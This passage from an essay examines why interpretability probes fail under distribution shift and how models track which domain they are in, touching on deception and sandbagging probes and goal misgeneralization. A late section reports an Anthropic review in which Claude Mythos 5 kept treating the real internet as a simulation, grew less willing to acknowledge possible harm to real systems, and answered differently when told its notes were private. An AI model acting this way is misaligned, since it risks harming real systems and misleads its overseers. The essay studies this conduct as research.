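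They needed some labelled examples from the new data to choose those components. To choose without labels, they had a language model judge from examples which components expressed a general contrast. This raised the score on the reports to 0.881, but on sandbagging only to 0.662. The components that the original probe relied on most were usually not the ones that transferred.

The same problem affects probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes on data progressively less like the test data. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 is chance. With Llama-3.1-8B and short answers, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when the training and test data matched, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 after training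 on one dataset from a different task. For long answers, the scores were 0.32, 0.03 and 0.04.

Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately, so the information was still present but its relation to the activations had changed. For short answers, they also tested a much simpler measure, the probability the model gives to its own answer. It scored 0.57 in every setting because it involves no training. Nearly all the probes scored lower than this once their training data no longer matched the test data.

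Even a change in formatting can affect a probe's score. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes for a disturbance injected into untrained networks scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new text with numbered sentences, but 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers shortened the text and moved every word to a new position, so the paper warns against concluding that the information was gone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations of several turns.

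Some probes keep working on shifted data without retraining. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model has mixed up which items in a text go together. In all six models tested, these probes remained better at spotting errors than the model's own confidence with new vocabulary, with new surrounding text and with more distracting material. Their average advantage was 0.10.

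### When fresh probes also fail

If a probe fails even when trained on the new data, the problem may lie in the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how well ten language models separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements by adding typos, changing the punctuation, negating them, putting the words in an unusual order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on statements altered the same way.

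The researchers also measured how improbable each model found the text, to estimate how much it differed from the model's training data. On simple factual statements, Llama-3.1-8B's probes began with AUCs of at least 0.96, but these fell as the text became more improbable. The slope ranged from −0.07 for a small Gemma model to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The decline was about as steep on questions that a model normally answered correctly as on the full set.

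Negation had almost no effect. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues conclude that those probes were at fault. Translation had a large effect, even though the translated text was no less probable under the model. This suggests that the internal states that separate true from false statements in ordinary English do so less well elsewhere, and so that the network itself was responding differently to the statements.

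But a new probe can also fail because the altered data contain less information. If enough letters in a statement are wrong, nobody can tell whether it is true, and a machine translation may change what a statement means. We can't attribute the failure to the network without knowing how well any method could do with the same input.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a way to calculate this and applies it to networks that combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σ², which reflects how precisely it measured the effect. The real effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network doesn't see. A statistician who knew τ² would give each study the weight

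w = 1/(σ² + τ²).

Garg trained probes to predict the logarithm of the total weight and scored them by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. τ² was usually the larger source of variation in familiar data, but σ² was the larger source in the shifted data. The R² of a probe on the largest network fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which might seem to show that the representation had got worse.

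Garg compares each score with two reference points. The floor is how well one can predict the total weight from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from everything the network receives. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

This share is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 in familiar data and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82 in the shifted data. It did not fall, so the representation kept about the same proportion of the available information, but the studies' results now contained less information about τ².

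However, the network's final estimates got worse after the shift. On familiar data, their error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², but on shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's. Part of this gap may come from how the later layers used what the earlier ones represented, though the ideal estimator also had the advantage of not having to infer τ².

The floor also matters for ordinary probing results. Garg reanalysed four well-known studies, including the one on Othello-GPT, and found that the input text alone could largely explain some of their results but not others.

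### Features that no longer lead to success

A network's later layers can have the same difficulty as a researcher's probe, because they too learned to read activations from particular data. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found evidence of this in a model that controls a robot arm. They trained it on one task after another while continuing to train it on examples of the earlier tasks. In familiar scenes, it lost almost none of its ability on the earlier tasks, but later training made it much worse at them when the researchers altered the scenes, for example by changing the lighting, the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Its success rate in altered scenes fell by an average of 40 to 48 percentage points in three groups of tasks and by 16 in a fourth.

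The researchers then used probes to read the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling from the model's activations. They tested probes trained in familiar scenes on both familiar and altered scenes, and also trained and tested new probes in altered scenes. Of these three conditions, the probes transferred from familiar to altered scenes did worst in 96.6% of comparisons for the hand and 92.9% for the object. For the object, their median R² was −1.32 in one part of the model and −3.33 in another, which is worse than always guessing the average position. The new probes did considerably better, so much of the information was still in the activations.

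The object's position is the more informative test, because the model has to work it out from camera images, whereas it receives its hand's position as an input. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the activations in altered scenes no longer line up with those in familiar ones. If so, the model's own action layers may have been unable to read a position that a new probe could still recover. The weights had also changed during the later training, so the result is not purely an effect of the shift.

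A network can also keep recognising what it needs to and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a video game in which a character runs through levels full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

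The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further tests suggested that they had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall that used to be next to the coin.

Agents can pick up a coin without looking for it, because it often lies in their path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

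More varied training largely prevented the problem. When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of a level was enough to train agents that could find it wherever it was.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes where agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though most of the extra keys were useless. The agents could evidently still recognise keys, and keys still opened chests, but the policy had depended on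 keys being scarce.

These results fit the idea that features can stay stable but no longer lead to success, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish this. The running agent might have a feature for coins that it doesn't use to steer, or no such feature. Two parts of the same agent can also learn different things. In the coin game, the part that predicts future rewards learned to assign high value to a particular location, while the part that chooses actions learned to move right.

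### Information and content

These experiments can measure natural information fairly directly. For example, they show that the living-room latent is a strong sign of its phrase in English and a weak one in French, and tests in more languages could map the rest of its domain. But on Millikan's account it also matters why a correlation holds, and we can't tell that from the scores. Before the researchers at Google DeepMind cleaned their data, a question mark was an excellent sign of a harmless prompt, but only because of how they had assembled the prompts.

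Finding information in a network also doesn't settle what the network represents, because information is so easy to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues found recognisable patterns for most of the directions they chose at random in BERT, and BERT is unlikely to have used all of them to represent something.

Baker and colleagues give an example of an error that a measure of information cannot detect. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet its states carry as much information about location as before. A fresh probe trained on those states would recover every position correctly. We can only find the mistake by considering how the person uses the states to guide their hand.

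A researcher usually adds a probe after training, so the probe isn't one of the consumers that give the network's features their content on Millikan's theory. If the probe classifies an honest answer as deceptive, the mistake belongs to whoever relied on the probe, and it isn't evidence that the network misrepresented anything.

The living-room latent's failure to activate on French text about living rooms is an error if the latent represents living rooms, but correct if it represents an English phrase. The AUC of 0.64 is compatible with both interpretations. Evidence about how the model uses the latent would help decide between them. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described its physical form as the bridge, which shows that later layers respond to that feature. A similar test could show whether the living-room latent makes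 a model write about sofas and fireplaces or merely complete an English phrase. On Millikan's account, one would also have to find out which of these effects reduced errors during training.

The coin game leaves a similar question open. The state that drives the agent rightwards could represent where the coin is, since moving right earned a reward in training only because the coin was there, or it could represent only a direction. Buckner would ask what the agent could learn from its mistakes. The agents trained with some of the coins moved don't answer this, because they were new agents rather than corrected versions of the old one. A better test would be to keep training the agent that had learned to run right, with the coins now in random places, and see whether the state that drove it rightwards comes to track the coin's position.

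## Can a model tell which domain it is in?

Retraining is one way to cope with a shift. But if a network had already learned different responses for lowland and hill pasture, it would only have to recognise which of the two a photograph showed. The shift would then be a move between familiar domains, and the weights would not need to change. Similarly, a fox that hunts in both woods can read the tracks correctly only if something shows it which wood it is in.

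### Signs of where a sign holds

On Millikan's account, an animal that uses a sign must keep track of where the sign holds. The simplest way is to never leave that domain. Bar-On reports that an animal that does leave may need to read other signs that mark the boundary. Houses mark it for the cat that hears barks in town and on the plains, and the smell of pines might mark it for the fox.

These boundary signs have domains too. If a forester plants pines in the west wood, the smell no longer distinguishes the two woods, and the fox would need another sign to detect this. The series has to end somewhere, presumably with a sign whose domain the animal never leaves.

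Millikan extends the requirement to language. In *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, she argues that reading a conventional sign mainly means determining which family of earlier uses it was copied from. If an office employs both Bill Brown and Bill Green, someone who hears "Bill is late" has to use context, such as whose desk is empty, to tell which one is meant. Millikan thinks hearers can usually do this without forming any idea of the speaker's intentions, just as people see objects without forming any idea of their retinal images.

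A language model that receives only text is in a similar position to this hearer, except that it can't look at the desks, so any boundary signs have to be in the text.

### Working out the domain from a cue

Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change a probability, so it can describe what successful tracking would involve. The cue changes the probability of each domain, and the domains determine how to read the sign:

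P(cow | pasture, cue) = sum over domains of P(cow | pasture, domain) × P(domain | cue).

Take the training photographs in which 90% of pastures were lowland, with a 0.95 probability of cows, and 10% were hill pasture, with a probability of 0.05. Suppose that dry-stone walls appear in 80% of the photographs of hill pasture and 10% of those of lowland pasture. When a wall is in view,

P(hill | wall) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47,

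P(cow | pasture, wall) ≈ 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.53.

One wall leaves the network unsure. But if several photographs come from the same farm, each wall multiplies the odds of a hill farm by eight:

| Evidence | Probability of a hill farm | Probability of cows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| One photograph with a wall | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Three photographs, all with walls | 0.98 | 0.07 |

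The last row assumes that the three photographs are independent evidence.

The starting figure of 0.10 comes from the training data. In a region where 80% of the pastures are in the hills, a single wall ought to raise the probability of a hill farm to 0.97 and lower that of cows to 0.08, but the network would still put the probability of cows at 0.53. So a network can learn the boundary sign perfectly but still misread it at first in a new region. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy for a similar problem: training a model on groups of datasets that share prior probabilities, so that it can estimate them from the earlier datasets before it handles the last one. Engineers could similarly show the network photographs from other farms in the region first.

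### In-context learning as inference about the domain

Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

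Their explanation starts from the documents in the training data. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, so a model that has to predict its next word benefits from working out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable behind each document a concept. The examples in the prompt make one concept more probable, and the model continues accordingly:

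P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

This has the same form as the calculation for the farms, with a concept in place of a domain. A concept is not quite one of Millikan's domains, because it is only a pattern in how text continues, and the pattern need not hold for a reason.

The prompt is itself unusual text, because after "German" a biography would go on to an occupation, not to Mahatma Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training distribution exactly will still make the best possible predictions, given enough examples, if the right concept is distinguishable from every other. Roughly, each example must provide more evidence for the right concept than the join between examples could provide against it. If each example multiplied the odds of the right concept over a rival by eight and each join divided them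 by at most three, ten examples would still multiply them by at least 18,000. If a join could divide them by ten, the theorem would give no guarantee.

They tested the idea with small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the training text came from only one concept, more examples did not help, which makes sense if networks learn to track domains by having to tell them apart. But rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The order of independent examples is not evidence of which concept they came from, so the networks tracked domains imperfectly at best.

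*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem also does not establish what large models do with ordinary prompts. The paper accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, citing Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who compared small networks with exact answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models, treating their outputs as the result of inference over hidden concepts. This view is common, but *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites Falck and colleagues as dissenters.

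In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested this more directly by looking at activations inside the network. They trained small networks to predict the rolls of loaded dice. Each sequence came from one die, but nothing in the input identified it. For each die, they calculated a task vector, which is the network's average activation after many rolls of that die minus its average over all the dice. Partway through a sequence, the activation was roughly a weighted average of the task vectors, plus a part that depended on the latest roll. The weights were close to the Bayesian probability of each die given the rolls so far, and they settled on the right die as the sequence grew.

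These weights inside the network are natural signs of the domain. Yan and colleagues also proved that two more layers could turn them into nearly ideal predictions. The proof shows only that the weights are usable, but the trained networks' predictions on familiar dice did follow the Bayesian pattern. The researchers found a similar arrangement in an instruction-tuned language model, where the weights shifted between personas as evidence accumulated in the prompt. The description failed for sequences with hidden strings of nested brackets, because no short summary of the earlier text is enough to predict what comes next.

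A network can follow Bayes' rule without working through the calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model doing in-context learning has no written-down prior to apply the rule to. Training has already shaped a direct response to each context, so the model's Bayesian behavior seems compatible with Millikan's view that perception translates signs without inferring their causes.

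### Representations that change during a conversation

If a model interprets the same words differently in different contexts, its internal states should change with the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found large changes of this kind. They gave yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, pairing each question with each possible answer. They then trained a probe to separate the model's activations for true answers from those for false ones.

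The probe worked well on new questions at the start of a conversation. When the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe classified false answers as true and vice versa. Perhaps it had detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that the probes had to separate true answers from false ones in both.

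They then had the model process two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the new probes still worked on general questions but gave reversed results on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

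Several findings suggest that the model was tracking something and not just becoming unstable:

- The changes were mostly confined to the topic of the conversation.
- When the researchers used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth with the speaker.
- When they added an exchange in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier claims about chakras, the representations moved part of the way back.
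- A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversations did.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adjust to the role it is playing. This is a kind of domain tracking, but the domain is a kind of text. On opposite day, "yes" is a sign that the answer is no, so a listener who knows the rule should reverse the answer they hear. The chakras conversation is different because no part of the world makes its claims correct. Adjusting to the role helps the model predict what the character would say next, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know about chakras.

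The direction that the probe found can be described in at least two ways. It might be a sign of truth in ordinary conversation and a sign of something else in role-play. Or it might always indicate what the current speaker would affirm, in which case the researchers labeled it wrongly. The experiments don't settle which description is right. The researchers measured activations after supplying the answers, so they couldn't easily check whether the direction affected what the model said. They also used only a few conversations. A long conversation about gardening would be a useful control, since tracking predicts that it shouldn't change the probe's results on the questions about chakras.

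Either way, the meaning of a probe's reading depends on the context, much as the meaning of a track depends on which wood it is in. The effect of an intervention also depends on context. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations along the same direction could have opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation.

### When a model misreads its surroundings

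A false early cue can also make a model track its domain badly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes security exercises in which its Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact connected them to the real internet.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated. To find out whether it could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the exercise separately to other copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the original model had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its written reasoning steps, attributed it to a simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest.

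An internal research model spent longer considering whether the internet it could reach was real. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, counted 66%. The original model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, but it later recognised a real company and stopped.

Anthropic does not discuss Millikan, so treating this as a failure of domain tracking is an interpretation. On that interpretation, the instructions served as a boundary sign. If they had been true, a genuine-looking security certificate would have indicated a carefully built exercise, but on the open internet it indicates a real system. The models kept applying the rule for exercises to certificates and other outputs after leaving the domain where that rule holds.

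The copies that were given the evidence separately had not received the instructions, so some of the difference might be reasonable. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent outputs the odds are about even, and after fourteen the probability that the internet is real exceeds 99%. A model that gives its instructions this much weight should therefore favour a simulation at first, then favour the real internet after enough outputs.

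Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record of the exercise at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers, but this fell almost to zero later, even as the evidence accumulated. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the answer as a private note (27% versus 13%). This is hard to explain as a reasonable response to the evidence, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning.

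The idea of a perfect replica makes such an error harder to correct. If a replica would produce exactly the same outputs as the real internet, each output is equally likely from either, so no number of outputs can change the odds. The two domains are then indistinguishable in much the sense that Xie and colleagues' theorem excludes. It was unlikely that anyone had built a copy of the entire internet for an exercise, and that should have counted against the replica.

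The model's own words may have contributed to the mistake. Late in the exercise, its context contained many of its earlier statements that the surroundings were simulated, but repeating the claim added no independent evidence for it. After the system replaced the accumulated context with a summary for the second time, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm jumped to about 40%. This is consistent with the context having sustained the mistake, but Anthropic did not identify a single cause.

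Weak evidence suggests that the network carried better information than its reasoning used. Anthropic examined 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated, using a tool that translates activations into text. For 44 of them, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can invent explanations, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as decisive. Recognising the domain would also not have been enough. When Anthropic edited the record to include stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility much more often but mostly carried on as before. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet did make it abandon its original plan.

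### Domains absent from training

All this assumes that the right domain is among those the model has learned. Xie and colleagues make that assumption in their theorem. When they tested their networks on prompts generated from new concepts, in-context learning failed.

A model that has to choose between familiar domains can become confident of the wrong one. Suppose that a network has learned about only two dice, one that rolls a six half the time and one that does so a tenth of the time. It then receives 100 rolls of a new die, 30 of them sixes. Compared with the second die, the first makes these rolls more likely by a factor of

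(0.5/0.1)^30 × (0.5/0.9)^70 ≈ 1,300.

If it started with even odds, the network should assign a probability of over 99.9% to the first die and predict a six with a probability of 0.5. The correct probability of a six is about 0.3, and more rolls would increase the probability that the network wrongly assigns to the first die.

A model could detect that something is wrong by checking how well its best explanation fits the evidence. For example, the first die should produce about 50 sixes in 100 rolls and would very rarely produce as few as 30. Similarly, a fox could notice that a wood smells like neither of the two it has hunted in. The unfamiliar smell wouldn't show what the tracks there indicate, but it would be a reason for caution.

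The model could also count the sixes instead of choosing between familiar dice. Yan and colleagues found that their networks could often predict unfamiliar dice from statistics of the current sequence, but only when the training data included enough different dice. The activations involved lay in a part of activation space nearly at right angles to the task vectors.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a similar threshold. The researchers trained networks to infer linear functions from examples, and varied the range of directions the functions' coefficients could take, from a narrow cone to every direction (180°). Networks trained on ranges below about 120° handled new functions within the range but failed outside it. Those trained on wider ranges could also handle functions from directions absent from training.

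These networks coped with new domains differently, by learning the sign relation afresh from examples. That works for dice because the sequence shows how often sixes occur, but a photograph of an empty pasture doesn't show how often cows live on pastures like it. After the disease led farmers to sell their herds, the photographs looked the same as before, so they contained no sign that the network had left its old domain. The network would need examples of which farms still had cows, or some other information about the disease.
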